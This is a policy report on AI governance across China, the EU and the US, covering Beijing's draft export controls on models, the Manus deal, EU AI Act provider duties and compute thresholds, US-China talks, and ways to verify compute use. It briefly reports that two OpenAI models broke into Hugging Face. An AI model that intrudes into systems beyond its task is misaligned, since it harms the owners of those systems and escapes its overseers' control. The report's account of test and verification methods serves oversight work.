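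The case of Manus showed that Beijing would also stop a company from leaving. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

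Manus had built its product largely on Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Qwen, so Meta was not buying a leading Chinese model. Beijing wanted to keep the engineers and their knowledge of how to make agents work. It also wanted to deter other companies from taking the same route. A Fudan University institute called this route "going abroad by taking a bath", because a company washes off its Chinese origin before selling itself.

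Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must now get official approval before going abroad. This may keep some knowledge in China, but it could also make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues at foreign conferences, and talented engineers may take jobs overseas before they become important enough to need approval.

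### Beijing considers controlling its best models

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in the weeks before July 8, 2026, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, including some the companies had not yet released. One source said officials had also discussed making it an offense under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who could invest in start-ups. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry also wanted to limit transfers of important training data.

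On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce published a milder proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its catalog of technologies that are banned from export or need an export license (商务部, 2026). The consultation closed on November 15.

荣 reports that the technology behind a large model would need a license if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
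- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The first threshold is the same as in the abandoned US controls on closed weights. It would probably catch few Chinese models, because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

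6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The limit on total parameters is much easier to reach. 荣 names Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. A developer can calculate the first two measures before training, but the third depends on what its competitors release.

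Officials would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require a license for those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. One of the conditions for controlling an agent is that it can break a job into at least 20 steps and complete them reliably. Officials would ban all exports of high-performing agents made for defense or critical infrastructure.

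How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as what it can do. The table is based on the commerce ministry's answers in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A from the state broadcaster 央视新闻.

| How foreigners get a model that needs a license | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or the developer's online service | Not an export of technology |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
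| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | Automatic license for the developer |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic license may be available for deploying the model there |
| By installing unpublished weights on their own servers | License required |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules exempt past open releases and would give future ones automatic licenses. Airbnb could therefore keep its copies of Qwen, and DoorDash its copies of Kimi. The draft is more lenient than the US order of June, which treated the use of Anthropic's models as an export. It is stricter than US law on future open releases, because US law exempts published weights without requiring the developer to apply.

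Until the final catalog takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers, including sales of intellectual property, licenses for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. The ministry would now learn of a sale like that of Manus before it closed.

*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then proceeded with open releases and foreign licensing. This suggests the procedure can be quick, at least for two companies that Beijing is happy to see succeed abroad.

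The ministry published its draft, including the proposed thresholds, and invited comments, whereas the White House kept its framework for testing frontier models private. Chinese developers still have to trust officials to apply the thresholds predictably, and 玉渊谭天 reports that companies are now more concerned about whether clearer instructions will follow.

### Why Beijing backs open models, and why it might stop

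The Chinese government has political and economic reasons to support open models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a feedback loop in which low prices attract users, their work improves the models, and the better models attract more users. At home, open weights let factories and local governments use AI without depending on one supplier. They also let Huawei adapt the most popular models to its chips without negotiating with each developer.

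Openness also helps Beijing present itself as a more generous partner than Washington. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and stresses its support for developing countries. The 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable gave other governments a reason to consider the offer.

A country, like a company, loses least from publishing its models when it is behind. If a Chinese model took the lead, publishing it would help American developers, who could download it, study it and run it on more and better chips than its creators have.

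More capable models are also more dangerous to publish, including for China. Two of the sources in The Straits Times said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. An open Chinese model of similar ability would help defenders in China, but anyone who wanted to attack Chinese banks or ministries could use it too. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use of the most sensitive models.

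The October draft contains part of that idea. It would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require licenses for technology that helps find software flaws. If officials count a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can do some of this work, as one of these technologies, the promise of automatic licenses for open releases could become much less generous without any change to the rule on size. Washington similarly allowed H200 sales by changing only its review policy.

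The evidence so far suggests that Chinese models will remain open. After months of discussing limits with companies, Beijing proposed to leave online access unrestricted and license open releases automatically. But the proposal would also give it a procedure for stopping an open release.

### Political control or a base for safety rules

Critics see the filing system mainly as an extension of censorship, and its design is good evidence for that view. The CAC is also the censor. At least 400 of the test questions must concern "socialist core values", and none has to test whether a model can help build a weapon. The strongest evidence is the exemption for weights published abroad. The filing requirement depends on whether the Chinese public can use a model, even though a model that could help a terrorist is equally dangerous wherever its users are.

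China's safety rules as a whole address more than threats to the Communist Party. The eight risks under "socialist core values" include terrorism and pornography, and most of the other 23 concern harms that Western regulators also care about, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules that would require companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours, and require a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

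China arguably has a working base of safety regulation, because officials can already examine a service before its launch, demand the developer's test results and keep it off the market. The US government has no comparable general power. Chinese regulators also turn advice into requirements fairly quickly. The rules for testing chatbots went from a committee document to a national standard in 14 months, and the 2025 framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control could become requirements in the same way.

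However, adding them to the current test would not be enough. The CAC's test mostly judges single answers. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester has to switch off its refusals, give it tools and let it work for hours. Testing also requires specialists in biology and computer security, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is more likely to employ them than a provincial internet office is. The test would also have to take place before a developer publishes the model's weights, wherever the users are.

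For now, the rules closely control what chatbots tell the Chinese public but only weakly control what China's most capable models can do. The export catalog could change that, because officials would learn of a powerful open release in advance and could require a safety test before granting a license. The ministry has named preventing misuse as one of its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But an automatic license leaves no time for such a test, and a developer could still offer the same model to foreigners through an app without a license.

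## The EU AI Act applied to US and Chinese models

The European Union's AI Act imposes the same written duties on US and Chinese developers. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even for free, wherever the company is based. Posting the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, counts as offering the model. China's filing rules, by contrast, do not cover weights published only for users abroad.

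### What developers must do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, since training DeepSeek V3 took about 33 times as many operations.

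The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and places further duties on its developer. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US controls on closed weights.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
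| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act partly exempts open models on the grounds that they help research and that published weights already provide some transparency. Weights don't reveal the training data, however, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, because publishing a model does not reduce the danger that someone will misuse it. A developer also loses the exemption if it requires large commercial users to buy a separate license, as some new Chinese licenses reportedly do.

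The systemic risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). China's test for chatbots covers none of these. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

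DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much can depend on the threshold. It uses 49 billion parameters at a time and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek V4*. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion = 9.4 × 10^24

This is 6 percent below the threshold, and training on 35 trillion tokens would have put V4 Pro above it. The Commission counts cumulative training, so DeepSeek's later work on the model may have raised the total above the threshold. An outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek has to evaluate V4 Pro for severe risks or only to publish a summary and a copyright policy.

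US chip controls make this problem worse by pushing Chinese developers to get more ability out of less computing power, which also keeps their models below a safety threshold based on computing power. Distillation has a similar effect. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model based on its abilities, but it has to act first.

### A European company that modifies DeepSeek V4

Suppose a German engineering company downloads V4 Pro, trains it further on technical manuals and sells the result as a design assistant. DeepSeek remains the provider of the original model. The German company becomes the provider of a new one only if it changes the model significantly, which the Commission normally assumes when the extra training takes more than a third of the original computation:

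9.4 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 3.1 × 10^24

A thousand H200s would need about three months for this, assuming they run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. If the manuals contain a billion tokens, as much text as roughly ten thousand books, and the company trains on them once, it uses far less:

6 × 49 billion × 1 billion = 2.9 × 10^20

The company's modification used about a ten-thousandth of the threshold amount of compute, so the company has none of the duties of a model provider, though other parts of the AI Act may apply to its product. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model.

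Cursor seems to have used about three times as much computing power to turn Moonshot's Kimi into Composer 2 as Moonshot used to train Kimi. That is about nine times the EU's threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider, so Cursor would probably count as one there. It would then have to document what it changed, which is hard to do without naming Kimi.

The calculation for V4 Pro is possible because DeepSeek published the two numbers it requires. If a developer keeps them secret and its customer can't estimate the computation, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for all others. For a model like V4 Pro, assuming it is below the systemic-risk threshold, the limit would fall from 3.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, so the customer could become a provider after about a hundredth as much training. *The 2025 Foundation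 Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, found that developers are most secretive about their training data and computing power, the kind of information this calculation needs.

A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a Chinese developer's license clearly excludes the EU, the provider's duties pass to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. A buyer therefore has to read the license as well as estimate the computation. According to Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, regulators worry that some buyers may not know they are using a Chinese model.

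### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the developer follows it, and may reduce a fine in light of the developer's commitment to the code. Developers that don't sign have to explain their own measures and can expect more questions from the Commission.

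| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |
| Not on the list of signatories | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports Meta's refusal. None of the Chinese developers appears to have refused publicly, as Meta did. Their absence from the list breaks no law and isn't unique to Chinese companies, since Meta didn't sign either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments in China in 2024, so they don't object to such promises in principle. They may see little benefit in signing a European code while they earn most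 of their money elsewhere.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) but did not change when these powers began. Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. V4 had no such delay because DeepSeek released it in April 2026 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*).

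The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the weights from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary or had not answered informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, would not name them, but several Chinese developers fit the description.

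On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. By early December it had not publicly announced a fine or recall under these rules.

The Act is harder to apply to developers with no European presence. The AI Office expects them to have appointed a representative, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm sells representation services, but the Act itself imposes this duty. However, the developer of an open model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations needs no representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact about the model. No public measure so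 far has specifically targeted a developer for lacking a representative.

The Commission's penalties also work best against companies with European revenue. The Commission could stop a Chinese developer from selling a closed model to European businesses. But it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU, and an order to withdraw an open model would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Hosting a model's weights does not make Hugging Face its provider, so the Commission can't simply transfer the developer's duties to Hugging Face.

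### What the training summaries disclose

AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for the compulsory summaries and grades them from A+ to F. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on August 7, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed four.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
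|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Tencent, Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax, M3 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu | No summary listed | No summary listed |

Apart from DeepSeek, the Chinese companies that published a summary did about as well as the American ones. The increase since August suggests the formal requests had some effect, but the researchers say the summaries are very hard to find, so they may have missed some earlier. Their separate list of 46 models with missing summaries includes no Chinese models. This doesn't mean that Alibaba or Moonshot complied, because the researchers found no summary from either company.

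Even a complete training-data summary reveals little. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that developers choose one of three size bands for their text, the largest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. A small open model from Hugging Face falls into the same band as Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek voluntarily gave a more precise figure when it announced that V4 was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Developers also state which kinds of source they used, but not in what proportions, and no one audits the answers.

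### Action against DeepSeek's app

European authorities acted against DeepSeek's app long before they could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without adequate protection.

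*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) finds the same complaints in several countries about unclear privacy policies, data transfers to China, the use of personal data for training, and weak protection of children. DeepSeek had no data protection representative in the EU until late May 2025. In South Korea, it cooperated with the regulator and restored its service within ten weeks, which suggests it can meet such demands when it wants to keep a market.

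These cases rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and concern what DeepSeek does with data on its servers. They don't ban the model, so the German company in the example could still run V4 on its own computers, though it would have to follow the GDPR itself. Even a perfect privacy policy for the app would not show whether V4 could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

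### Whether common rules build trust

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen argues that regulation which supports innovation builds the trust that innovation needs. A buyer comparing an American model with a Chinese one could benefit from having the same information about both, because the buyer would not have to trust either government's opinion of the other country's companies.

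The US government sees European rules mainly as a burden on American companies. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) reports that Washington lobbied heavily over the Code of Practice and that the Commission missed its deadline of May 2, 2025. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and regulations that he said discriminated against American technology while giving China's largest companies "a complete pass". The threat was not specifically about the AI Act, but it shows that Washington was willing to use export controls in a dispute with allies over regulation.

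The charge of discrimination is wrong about the AI Act's text but partly right in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose European customers, so they have to answer the Commission, while a Chinese developer that only publishes weights risks much less by ignoring it. The Commission can reply that it questioned these two companies because their models had caused incidents, and that it also wrote to companies that had disclosed nothing. Its reply would be stronger if it named the developers that failed to answer, whatever their nationality.

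For now, buyers can't compare US and Chinese models in much detail, because the information the AI Office collects is largely confidential and the public summaries are vague for both. The summaries also don't cover how a model behaves under attack, which might matter more to a bank than price. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter calling for the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their computing power and test results.

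Testing would depend less on Chinese cooperation than disclosure does. The AI Office needs OpenAI to provide access to a closed model, but it can download Kimi or GLM and test it without asking. It could then publish results for American and Chinese models tested under the same conditions, which CAISI has done only in reports about Chinese developers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it would have to choose a few models at a time. It would still rely on developers to report their training data and internal security failures.

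## Talks, treaties and verification between the United States and China

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US officials say the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has published detailed terms, and most earlier international commitments on AI are equally loose. A firmer agreement would require a way for each country to check what the other does with its chips and models.

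### What the meetings produced

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive the talks, though relations were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington had just sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

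The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US side proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. The Chinese State Council published almost the same text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace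 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preference, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side describes.

If an AI agent on an American company's servers broke into a Chinese bank by mistake, as two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. A quick warning through the incident channel could stop them from retaliating. But the US government would have to admit that an American company had lost control of a model, and Chinese officials would have to believe it. The White House did not define an incident, so it is also unclear whether a government should send a warning when a company publishes a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds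 Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

Older channels have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

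On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

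The meeting went ahead anyway and lasted an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat speeches. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump rejected global rules that could hold the technology back. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentions an exchange of testing methods.

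Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in the middle of a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

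### Who has promised what

Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, so it is better documented than Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks. But it is a political statement, and neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

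| Commitment | United States | China | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Political statement |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Voluntary promises by companies |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not a signatory | Binding on states that ratify it |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Leaders' statement |
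| Network of testing institutes, 2024 | Member | Not a member | Technical cooperation |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Voted against the panel's membership | Supports it | Advice and discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed in 2025 | Not involved | Founder | Cooperation among members |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Announced without detailed terms |

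Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but the declaration did not require anyone to test models or share results. One result of the summit was the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, including the United States and China.

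Sixteen developers made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, listed 12 published frameworks in March 2025. All 12 came from signatories, so 60 percent of signatories had kept this part of the promise a month after the deadline. Those without a listed framework included all three Chinese signatories, but also the French developer Mistral and South Korea's Samsung. A published framework also makes a release easier for outsiders to criticize. Zhipu strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards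 before publishing the weights, but it had not stated a limit, so nobody could say whether the release kept the Seoul promise.

The Council of Europe convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It is the closest thing to international law on AI, but it does little for US-China relations. China took no part in it, and the United States is not bound by its rules because it has signed but not ratified the convention. It also does not cover national defense and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

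The two governments disagree most about who should make global rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual dialogue among governments and a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's effects. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members over US objections. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel, a position it repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios welcomed the dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

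In July 2025, China also proposed its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organization gives Beijing a way to offer models and training to countries that feel excluded by US controls. Nothing about it so far suggests that China would let foreigners inspect Chinese developers.

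In September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new bilateral talks, limited to safety and alerts, meant that China was moving towards the narrower American approach. The spokesperson responded by repeating China's support for the UN, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. China seems willing to talk to Washington about accidents while seeking broader rules where it has more allies.

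Since November 2024, CAISI has cooperated with counterparts in nine other places, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, through a network of government testing institutes that does not include China. In February 2025, Chinese universities and research institutes, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association can represent China in technical meetings but has no power to examine a developer's unreleased model. The Cyberspace Administration has power over public chatbots, but it mostly tests for different things than the foreign institutes do.

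### Counting chips and data centers

Suppose the two governments agreed that developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing it. Both have used that number, the United States in its abandoned control on weights and China in its draft export catalog. To catch a developer that trains such a model secretly, inspectors would have to know how much computing power it needs. An H200 that runs at 40 percent of its peak speed of 989.5 teraflops performs:

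0.4 × 989.5 trillion × 86,400 seconds = 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day

10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) = 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore use 100,000 chips for 29 days or 10,000 chips for about ten months. Including servers and cooling, 100,000 chips would draw around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Satellites can find the cooling equipment and power lines of such a site fairly easily. Ten thousand chips would draw about 14 megawatts and would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centers.

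Each country could start by declaring its large data centers and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could compare the declarations with satellite images, electricity use and manufacturers' sales records. They could also visit and count servers without looking at any model. These checks would reveal the location of a country's computing power, which military planners would like to know, but not how developers train their models.

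If SemiAnalysis' estimate of smuggled chips is even roughly right, an honest declaration of China's chips would give US prosecutors evidence of smuggling, so Chinese companies would have a strong reason to leave those chips out. An agreement would probably need to promise that the US government would not use the declarations to punish past smuggling, which Congress might find hard to accept.

### Checking where a chip is

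A chip can help to prove its own location. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank IAPS in 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe a method based on the time a message takes. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds puts an upper limit on the distance:

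4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometers

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds, it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a signal would take at least that long to travel the roughly 2,600 kilometers to Shenzhen and back. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it into another machine near the server. It also gives only a rough location, which can show that a chip has left Malaysia but not which company is using it.

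The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, starting with its Blackwell chips. The technology is therefore fairly close to being usable against ordinary smugglers, but it is less clearly ready for use against a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory.

Beijing has treated location checks on chips as a threat. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. A location check requires neither, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that a US-designed chip does nothing beyond the check. China would also gain nothing from accepting the checks, because Washington proposed them to enforce its own export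 controls.

If chip location checks were part of a US-China agreement, they would have to apply to both countries. China could run some of the trusted servers and examine the software, and the checks would cover Huawei's chips and American chips in Texas as well as exported chips. US companies might object to reporting the location of their chips to Beijing, much as Chinese companies object now.

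### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell whether they were used to train a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, which nobody can reconstruct from it. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. To test the record, inspectors would rerun small parts of the training on a computer both sides trust, without taking the weights away.

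Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden training run, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

This is a good result for a few hundred inspections, but it holds only if inspectors can choose from all the chips and nobody can forge the fingerprints. The inspections wouldn't find a training run on undeclared chips.

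*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the American think tank RAND, is less optimistic about the hardware. It examines how states could oversee work on thousands of advanced chips while protecting secrets, and describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on separate devices attached to the chips, which could for instance record data passing between servers. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. No single method has to be perfect, because a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

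Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development and use, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested against attacks. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready, since governments already interview staff and protect informants in other fields. But these methods may be harder to use in China, where an engineer who reports a state-backed company to foreigners risks prison. Verification devices avoid that risk, but neither country has reason to trust one built by the other.

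An agreement verified only through declarations, satellite images and site visits could start soon and would deter large, careless violations. A ban on training certain models would need verification hardware that is still unfinished. Verification also gets harder as developers need less computing power to achieve the same abilities, because a dangerous model could then be trained on a cluster too small to detect by satellite.

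### Sharing test methods and testing together

Governments can share some testing methods at almost no risk, such as how they switch off a model's refusals, how many attempts they allow and how they decide that an attack has succeeded. But a full set of questions on biological weapons could help a terrorist, and developers could train their models on any secret tasks that were disclosed. Each government could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions before a test. If it later showed the questions to inspectors, they could use the fingerprint to verify that it had not replaced the difficult ones.

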